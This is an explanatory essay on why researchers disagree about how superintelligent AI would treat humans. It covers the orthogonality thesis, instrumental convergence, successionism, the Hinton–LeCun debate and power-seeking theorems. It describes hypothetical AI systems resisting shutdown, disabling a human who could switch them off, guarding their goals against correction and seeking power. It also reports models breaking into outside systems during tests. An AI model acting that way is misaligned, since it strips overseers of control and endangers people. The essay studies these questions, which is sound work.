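# Why experts disagree about whether advanced AI would treat humans well

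## What do experts disagree about when they ask how AI would treat humans?

Researchers disagree about how AI systems more capable than people would behave toward people. Some expect such systems to be friendly, or at worst harmless. Others expect them to push humanity aside in pursuit of their own aims, and many think such systems are further off, or easier to control, than the worried side believes. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, traces the debate to the mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and to Norbert Wiener, who warned less than a decade later that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives. Today the debate is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in practically every field, and its attitude toward humans.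 "Attitude" here means how a system is disposed to act when human interests are at stake, whether or not it feels anything.

On 27 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation on the subject between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher who works at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had planned on a debate, but the two agreed on much more than expected. They differed mainly about speed. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI research until they are more competent than any human expert, at above 50% before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20%. Neither thought the gap was enormous. They agreed that civilization needs a sensible plan on either estimate,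 and that antagonizing China is a mistake if the plan will need a global treaty.

Some of that agreement is recent. In 2025, Erdil appeared on Patel's podcast with Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at the automation startup Mechanize. The description of that episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gives their expected date for AGI as 2045 or later. At the time, they thought an intelligence explosion was implausible and the whole "alignment" framing was wrong. By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, and he gave a one-in-five chance of something much faster.

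Patel says the two also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat humans, whom they would far outnumber and outthink, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. They discussed whether superintelligence would resemble descendants or invaders, whether AIs will care about humans by default, and whether AIs will become less nice as they grow more powerful. A person could easily be optimistic on one of these questions and pessimistic on another. For example, someone might think that today's chatbots do care about their users, in whatever sense a chatbot can, but expect AIs to stop caring once they no longer depend on anyone's approval.

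Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that he does not expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years. He claims that, unless the AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control, and misaligned AIs, meaning AIs with aims that their developers and users did not intend, will be in charge. A forecaster can think this loss of control is likely and still be unsure whether it would kill everyone.

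### What "benign" can mean

For the purposes of this dispute, an AI is benign if it is disposed to leave people alive, free and at least as well off as before. Very different kinds of AI could meet that description.

One possibility is an AI that values people. The journalist Carl Franzen argues in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that any AI able to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's continued existence. Emmett Shear, of the AI company Softmax, wants developers to aim for this outcome by building systems with a capacity for genuine care.

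An AI could also be indifferent to people and still not harm them, because its aims didn't conflict with theirs or because harming them would hinder its aims more than help. If that changed, nothing in the AI itself would stop it from harming people, so its safety would depend on its circumstances as much as on the AI.

The AI could also simply obey. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, defends this possibility against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known statement of the case for danger. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. On that view, developers don't have to do the much harder job of reproducing human values in a machine. The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools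 or Aligning Creatures?* presents Shear's objection that obedience itself becomes dangerous as systems grow more powerful, since some of the people giving the orders will have bad intentions. An AI that is safe for its owner could still be disastrous for everyone else. Franzen's larger fear is also of people with bad intentions.

Evidence for one of these dispositions is often poor evidence for another. If a model carries out every instruction in a test, it is obedient, at least under test conditions, but that is very little evidence of what it would do without instructions. Two optimists can therefore agree that "AI will be fine" while making incompatible predictions about what the AI will be like.

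The main arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous do not assume that it would hate humans. A construction firm that drains a marsh has no feelings about the frogs, but it harms them because it wants the land and gives their interests no weight. Connor Leahy, an AI developer who expects a bad result by default, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that "the AI hates us" is not at all how he would put it. He argued that humans control the planet and chimpanzees do not because intelligence lets humans achieve what they want, and that machines more intelligent than us would have the same advantage in pursuing whatever goals they had.

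A machine would probably have no reason to hate anyone, but that does not answer the argument. An answer has to give grounds for thinking that the machine's goals would not conflict with human interests, that it would give those interests some weight, or that people could stop it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google came closer at a 2023 conference in Toronto, described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, when he said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be right about deliberate extermination, but people hunted the moa of New Zealand to extinction without, as far as anyone knows, intending to.

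### Disagreement about what would be bad

Not everyone in the dispute would mourn the outcome that the others fear. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and a Turing Award winner, holds that AI will succeed humanity and that people should welcome it. He set out the argument in an interview with Patel in September 2025, in four steps:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single agreed view of how to run the world.
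2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton said it follows that control passes to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. A pessimist would reject little in these steps. Leahy believes something close to the last one, and Patel immediately accepted all four but remained worried. Sutton disagrees with the pessimists about how to feel about the conclusion. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and be horrified. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, he recommends meeting the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". At the Toronto conference, he suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools and called it unethical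 to hold powerful ones as slaves.

Patel objected that kinship is a weaker reason to accept succession than Sutton supposes. Nazis were human, he argued, and nobody would calmly hand power to a coming generation of them just because they were family. Sutton granted that succession could go well or badly, and said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. He did not explain how a change he regards as inevitable could be voluntary for people who do not want it.

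Google co-founder Larry Page seems to hold a view similar to Sutton's. He has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024).

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacked such views in *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026. He divides "successionists", people who believe that AIs should replace humans, into two groups. Accelerationists, among whom he counts Sutton, want more intelligence and complexity in the universe and see superhuman AIs as humanity's rightful heirs. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Hendrycks argues that if AIs felt more pleasure per watt than people and could exist in far greater numbers, total utilitarianism would favour giving them nearly everything. He cites a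 paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that describes a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He considers the utilitarians the greater threat because he thinks they are more common among the industry's leaders and their view sounds kind.

Hendrycks takes his numbers from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. Critch estimates that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they think AIs will be morally better than us, and about one in twenty because they think AIs will be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, so they are limited evidence. The essay also dwells on who at Anthropic has lived with or married whom, which is weak evidence about what any of those people would do, and Hendrycks concedes that possibly none of them would endorse extinction. Successionists also face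 the problem that a superintelligence with arbitrary goals would have no more reason to fill the cosmos with happy AIs than to keep people alive. Anyone who wants AIs to replace humans for the sake of wellbeing still has to get the AI's goals right, so the same factual questions matter to them as to everyone else.

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Émile Torres (2026), a longtime critic of these movements, argues that the word "successionism" lets too many people escape criticism. Torres points to technologists who reject AI heirs but want posthumans, transformed versions of themselves, to replace the biological species. Milder views also make it hard to say who counts as a successionist. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. He told her that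 this was not his preferred outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying.

These differences can distort a comparison of forecasts. Hendrycks recalls that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to all intelligent life originating on Earth, including AIs, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. A future in which humans vanish and contented AIs flourish is a catastrophe in terms of hx-risk but hardly one in terms of x-risk. Two forecasters could be equally confident in that future and still report very different chances of disaster. The usual remedy is to define an existential catastrophe in advance as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. That definition excludes a future in which a kind machine keeps people in comfortable captivity, even though such a machine isn't benign, because the people are not free.

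### Finding the beliefs that matter

Even when people agree on which outcome they are debating, they can argue for hours over premises that have no bearing on it. A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if they changed their mind about it. The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, built a method of disagreement around this idea and published an account of it in 2016 under the name "double crux". Two people who disagree about a conclusion look for another statement on which they also disagree and which could change either one's mind about the conclusion. The method has worked if both accept the same if-then statements and so know what fact would settle the matter, even if they still disagree.

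A belief is a crux for someone if giving it up would change their conclusion. In an invented example, an engineer who expects advanced AI to be dangerous and a biologist who expects it to be safe argue mostly about whether it would be conscious. The engineer is sure that it would be, and the biologist finds the idea absurd. If the engineer supposed that the AI felt nothing, she would still think it dangerous, since a chess program plays to win without feeling anything. If the biologist supposed that it was conscious, he would still think it safe, because its makers will have trained it to be helpful and can switch it off if the training fails. Consciousness is therefore not a crux for either of them. Better candidates are whether the training would last and whether the switch would work, which the biologist's answer takes for granted.

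Whether a belief is a crux depends on the conclusion in question. Kokotajlo and Erdil both say that civilization needs a plan, so the gap between Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 20% makes no difference to that conclusion. The gap may well matter to whether AI companies should pause now, which Erdil considers premature. For people who think in probabilities, being a crux is also a matter of degree, and a premise that would shift a forecast from 30% to 29% is hardly a crux.

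Four claims are the obvious candidates in the dispute over how AI would treat people:

- Greater intelligence brings good will toward people, so that an AI able to destroy humanity would also see why it should not.
- Most goals, if an AI pursues them capably enough, lead it to seek power over people.
- Training gives AI systems a care for people that lasts as they become more capable.
- Economic incentives would protect people even from an AI that cared little about them.

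People who expect danger usually accept the claim about power and reject the other three. The test can miss a crux that consists of two beliefs. An optimist who trusts both training and economic incentives, for example, may change their conclusion only after giving up both beliefs, because either one is enough to support it.

### Who holds which position now

No estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe is widely accepted, and within the past year several prominent people have changed what they emphasize, so the date of a statement matters.

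Yudkowsky and Soares hold the most pessimistic position, which they state in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had already written in 2023 that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions is that everyone on Earth dies.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he speaks on these matters as a private citizen. On 16 November 2026, he estimated a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's goal for alignment as a superintelligence that does what people ask in the way they mean it, which puts him with those who want obedience first. His doubts come largely from how developers train these systems. Mowshowitz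 (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as putting the danger over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed.

According to the Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI*, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both believed by January 2024 that AI as capable as humans at almost any intellectual task could end humanity. Both had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition is more measured. According to Veiga, it finds early signs in current systems of some capabilities relevant to a loss of control, though not at levels that could enable one, and describes the likelihood, nature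 and timing of the risk as "unusually ambiguous".

Some recent warnings came from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic Was Meant to Be the More Responsible AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he accused the company of not acting responsibly. According to Veiga, Coxon put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at 10%. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, gave a figure above 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that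 other AI researchers backed the extinction warning, while the Pentagon rejected it.

On 1 October, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now at his own company, AMI Labs, has "zero concerns" about human extinction. That summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun attributes the break-ins to leaky sandboxes, meaning flaws in the closed environments that were supposed to contain the models. He has a point, and observers noted that people had disabled some of the guardrails in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases. But although a leak explains how a model could reach an outside system, it doesn't explain why the model broke in.

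Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*, regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. Narayanan argued in a June 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast that AI is powerful but ultimately controllable, and that it will reshape society slowly. His argument hardly concerns AI's attitude toward people, which matters much less if people keep control.

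The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, responded to Coxon two days after the resignation. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and credited him with showing what people inside the labs think, but called the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and a distraction from harms that AI already causes. The statistician Olle Häggström had described a similar divide in July. In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, he separates people who warn that AI is dangerous because it is not intelligent enough from those who, like him, warn that it is rapidly becoming too intelligent. Both groups want far-reaching regulation. Häggström used to hope that they could form a united front, but he has grown less confident because they disagree so deeply about what AI is and where it is heading.

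## Does greater intelligence bring good will toward people?

Franzen reassures readers that an AI able to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. This assumes that intelligence shapes what a mind wants. People who warn about AI usually reject that assumption, citing the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake rather than as a step toward something else.

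Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular ("orthogonal") axes of a graph, and argues that an agent could in principle exist at more or less any point on it. For example, a superintelligence might have the sole fundamental goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or it might want as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a brilliant mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might soon lose its intelligence.

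The idea goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference entry by Yudkowsky, cites Hume's remark that reason does not forbid preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone with that preference would be monstrous but could still form accurate beliefs and make good plans.

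Bostrom's thesis can be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. An agent could have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also be so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

### Why a clever machine might keep a silly goal

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips is unlikely to reject that goal as stupid, because it would need some standard for comparing the goal with the alternatives. Suppose it considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems. Its goal is still to make paperclips while it is deciding, so it would compare the options by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its present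 goal would almost always lead to more. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he doesn't want the murders that would follow.

In exceptional cases, an AI might change its own goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximizer and all its paperclips unless it adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it complies, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of paperclips the size of Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer calculates that complying will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal for that reason and not because of any moral insight.

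### Possible minds and probable ones

People who invoke orthogonality may have any of three claims in mind:

- Superintelligent minds with no good will toward people are possible.
- Such minds are likely, because intelligence tells us little about goals and few goals leave room for people.
- Such minds are what present training methods would produce.

Bostrom's arguments support the claim about possibility. He adds in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Yudkowsky defends a stronger version, also about which minds could exist, that says a mind that wants paperclips need not be twisted or inefficient. He argues that if aliens offered us a fortune for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and a machine that simply wanted paperclips could reason the same way.

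*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that debaters move from claims about what is possible to claims about what is likely without noticing. It reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In a reworded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility, though an early comment may have tipped them off. Both samples are tiny, but the criticism is fair because "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated" to people who have studied statistics.

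Arguments that bad goals are likely, and not just possible, often rely on counting the possible goals. *The problem* (2025), a statement of the case for danger from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. That may be true, but developers do not pick goals at random, just as aircraft manufacturers build planes that fly even though most possible arrangements of aluminum would not. The forum post makes a similar point: software engineers overwhelmingly want to avoid wiping out the world, and that could outweigh a good deal of technical difficulty. It also suggests that a mind might be unable to model social behavior well without some real sense of social responsibility, in which case this part of intelligence would bring some decency with it.

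In addition to its counting argument, MIRI argues that developers cannot reliably train a model to have the goals they want. The argument for danger depends on that claim, or a similar one about whatever method produces the first superintelligence. The possibility of a superintelligence without good will matters because, as Yudkowsky puts it, people can build a nice AI, but they can also fail, in which case the AI will not automatically decide to be nice instead. Pessimists seldom get credit for the encouraging part of this view, that people can build a nice AI.

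Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the failures would be large enough to matter. In his example, an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. He also told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a good answer to stories in which a machine takes an instruction too literally. It is much weaker evidence about motives, since a model that understood morality perfectly but didn't care about it could give the same reply. MIRI warns that an AI can pass its developers' ethics test without having human values.

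The orthogonality thesis could also be false in a way that makes things worse for people. In the discussion on Arbital, Christiano called 99% confidence in the thesis "clearly crazy", at least if it covers minds of arbitrarily high efficiency. He thought it possible that only some goals, such as goals about the system's own sensory input, can stay stable in a powerful AI, because trainers cannot properly supervise any others. Human values might then be among the goals that a superintelligence could not keep.

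### Would a superintelligence discover morality?

The oldest objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently rational mind would discover what is right and then want to do it. Kant believed something close to this. According to Häggström, it would protect us only if three things are true: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it.

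*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, defends the objection but concedes that it depends on moral realism, which the post considers about 85% likely. That figure covers only the existence of moral truths. If someone gave the other two conditions even odds each, and treated all three as independent, the chance that all three hold would be about 21%. The post also argues that if realism is false then nothing matters, so we may as well bet that it is true. Even if that is a good reason for a person to live as though realism were true, it is no reason to expect a machine to be kind.

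Bostrom replies that even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully grasps them is moved by them, a machine could be a superb planner and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could plan brilliantly around his odd preference either way. Some philosophers would rather define intelligence so that it includes having reasonable aims. Yudkowsky answers that if a machine can build a shell around a star to collect its energy, refusing to call it "intelligent" does not make it less powerful.

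It is also far from certain that the moral truth would favor human survival, so a superintelligence could be moral without being benign toward people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered the possibility that true morality means maximizing pleasure. A machine acting on that truth would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best design for that.

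Häggström admits that his argument that a machine would keep its goal is partly circular, because it assumes that final goals of any kind can be stable, which would be false if the Tall Order were true. He also credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with a middle position. A mind that keeps revising its goals could settle on almost any goals under the orthogonality thesis, but only on the true morality under the Tall Order. Armstrong's alternative is that there might be a limited number of stable outcomes, some good for people and some not, and developers would have to start the AI off close to a good one. Häggström is skeptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers his estimate of the danger without removing it. That seems reasonable when the philosophical question is unsettled and so much depends on the answer.

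### Do the two premises use "intelligence" in the same sense?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different problem. They reduce the argument for danger to the orthogonality thesis and the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

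To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, but more of it. General intelligence also includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having, as people sometimes do. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a goal that someone else has fixed. A chess program has plenty of instrumental intelligence, but it threatens nobody because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

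Müller and Cannon imagine a descendant of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. In the usual stories, such a machine works out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never works out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its insights should stop there, and call this limit "arbitrary".

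Häggström answers that the machine can think all of those thoughts, including that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's total happiness. But it has no reason to care, because its goal is to win at Go. If "more important" means more important by the machine's own standard, then nothing is more important than Go, and a superintelligence would be good at rejecting false claims to the contrary. The machine uses its intelligence only to pursue its goal, so the argument requires only instrumental intelligence.

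I think this reply succeeds against the charge of ambiguity, but it leaves something open.

Häggström's machine has one definite final goal, but real systems may not. He says it is debatable whether humans have final goals at all, and he attributes our habit of revising them to confusion about what we want. An AI with similarly confused goals might reason its way to different ones, as people do, though these would not necessarily be better. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they say the risk deserves study in case their own conclusion is wrong.

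### Optimists who accept the thesis

LeCun has "zero concerns" about extinction, yet he relies on a version of orthogonality. Harrison Dupré, in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, reports LeCun's argument that evolution gave humans their drives to dominate and submit. LeCun also argues that most people have no trouble leading groups of people smarter than themselves, as political and military leaders do all the time. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a lust for power.

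Bostrom and Yudkowsky could agree with nearly all of this. They would add that evolution also gave humans their better qualities, so if a machine has no inborn ambition because it never evolved, it has no inborn compassion either. Bostrom writes that an intelligent social species might well feel loyalty or care about its reputation, but that an artificial mind need not care about such things.

The two camps draw opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about what goals an AI will have by default. LeCun expects it to have the goals engineers give it, within limits they set. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it could easily end up with different goals, and that a machine with no desire for power in itself might still seek power to achieve its other goals. LeCun's own premise makes it very important that his confidence in engineers is justified. If intelligence does not supply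 motives, it will not correct bad ones, and a mistake in the goals will remain when the machine becomes superintelligent.

### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton wants developers to build good will into AI. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that keeping AI submissive would not work, because systems much smarter than us would find ways around any restriction. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton instead proposes giving AI models something like maternal instincts, so that they "really care about people" even after they surpass us. He said that the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

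Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal instincts assumes the orthogonality thesis, because nobody would need to design care into AI if intelligence brought it. Hinton also gives a reason to think the care would last. In *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, Rogelberg (2025) quotes him as saying that most of these AI mothers would not want to lose the instinct "because they don’t want us to die". Gandhi would likewise refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. A machine's tendency to protect its goals would work in our favor if someone had already given it the right ones, but Hinton admitted that he does not know how to do that technically.

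Hinton has kept returning to the idea of a motherly AI. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because you can fire an assistant but not your mother. But if nobody can dismiss an AI, its instincts have to be right the first time. In *Hinton吹哨了*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, 听雨 (2026) writes that Hinton's attention has moved from how to restrain AI toward why a superintelligence would want to treat people well.

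Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded World Labs, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Her objection would still matter even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it does not decide where the family lives. Similarly, people in the care of such an AI might be safe and well fed without being free. Shear, speaking at the same conference, preferred building collaborative relationships between humans and AI to trying to instill human values.

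LeCun responded that Hinton had proposed a simplified version of LeCun's own plan. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. The two most important guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. Below these would be many simpler ones, such as not running people over. Hinton thinks submission is hopeless, so the two agree only on empathy.

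LeCun has described how empathy might work in such a design. A fixed module would score the AI's situation, and perceiving joy in nearby humans would count as good. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that this doesn't solve the hard part of alignment. Because the drive rewards perceiving joy, a very capable machine might find ways to produce smiling faces that have little to do with anyone's happiness.

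Hinton and LeCun still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarizes a July 2025 interview in which Hinton rejected LeCun's optimism and compared today's AI to a cute tiger cub. Hinton also wants safeguards beyond maternal instincts. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

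## Would most goals lead an AI to seek power over people?

An AI that doesn't want power for its own sake could still find it useful, as nearly everyone does with money. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AIs with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and Bostrom are the best-known advocates of the claim. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, makes the case with a robot that plays chess. The argument runs roughly as follows:

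1. The robot takes whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best, and its goal is to win at chess.
2. Some of those actions change the robot itself. A better algorithm would improve every game it ever plays, so self-improvement is worth a great deal.
3. It also has reason to guard its present goal, as Häggström's paperclip maximizer does.
4. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it has reason to prevent that too.
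5. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess gives the robot no reason to care who loses them.

Omohundro concludes that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He doubts that barriers would help much, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. But *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves room for designers to prevent them.

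It also assumes that the robot has consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to find such flaws in itself and remove them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney is skeptical of arguments like this, but *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) also assumes a consistent agent, to test what follows.

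Bostrom generalized the argument in 2012. His list of convergent means includes self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He argued that having these would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. Most of the philosophical critics accept something like the first claim but dispute that the second follows from it.

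### Does a machine need a survival instinct?

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article in *Scientific American* arguing against fears of an AI takeover. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the public argument that followed, which began over whether a machine would have a survival instinct only if engineers built one in.

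Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued that a robot could act against a person without hatred or a survival instinct. He described a toy problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the problem has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best solution for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button.

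LeCun gave five replies. He argued that the robot's interest in survival would end once it delivered the coffee, and that nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He also said that people could add new terms to the objective if the machine misbehaved, that the machine would remain vulnerable to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralize it would win. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would be stupid enough to build one.

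No one in these replies denies that the robot in Russell's problem would press the button. LeCun did say that such subgoals are much weaker than hardwired drives, and asked what else could explain why orangutans, which are not social, do not try to dominate. But orangutans are poor evidence about a machine that plans far ahead. Russell was right on the narrow point that self-preservation does not need a built-in drive.

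Zador objected that killing the human is a strange solution to the coffee problem, because a robot of limited power would risk retaliation and an all-powerful one could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. People in that scenario might be unharmed, but they would have lost control of the machine.

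On safeguards, LeCun noted that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since a company full of clever people had given a very powerful system the wrong objective. Both had a case, because Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. But Facebook's software did not try to stop the correction. LeCun's plan to add terms to the objective later works only if the machine does not resist, and by Omohundro's argument a machine has reason to protect its existing goal.

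Bengio, who was moderating, concluded that the dispute was about whether people can handle the gap between a machine's objectives and human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not accept even the remaining risk. Alexander Turner, an AI researcher writing as TurnTrout, later complained about the exchange in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*. He thought both sides made good points but should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy for an AI, or that an AI learns to seek it.

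### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner had tried to answer part of that question mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) models an agent that moves between a finite number of situations, called states, and collects a reward in each. A reward function, which assigns a number to every state, represents the agent's goal.

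For example, an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to room A, and the right door leads to a hall from which the agent can enter room B, C or D. The agent stays forever in the room it enters, and only that room's reward counts. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal draws each room's reward independently from the same distribution, say a random number between 0 and 1.

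Each room then has a one-in-four chance of being the best. The left door is optimal only if A is best, so the right door is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. Any other distribution gives the same answer, as long as ties have zero probability. If room A represents being switched off, three quarters of the possible goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown, although none of them places any special value on survival. If the right door led to 99 rooms, the share would be 99%.

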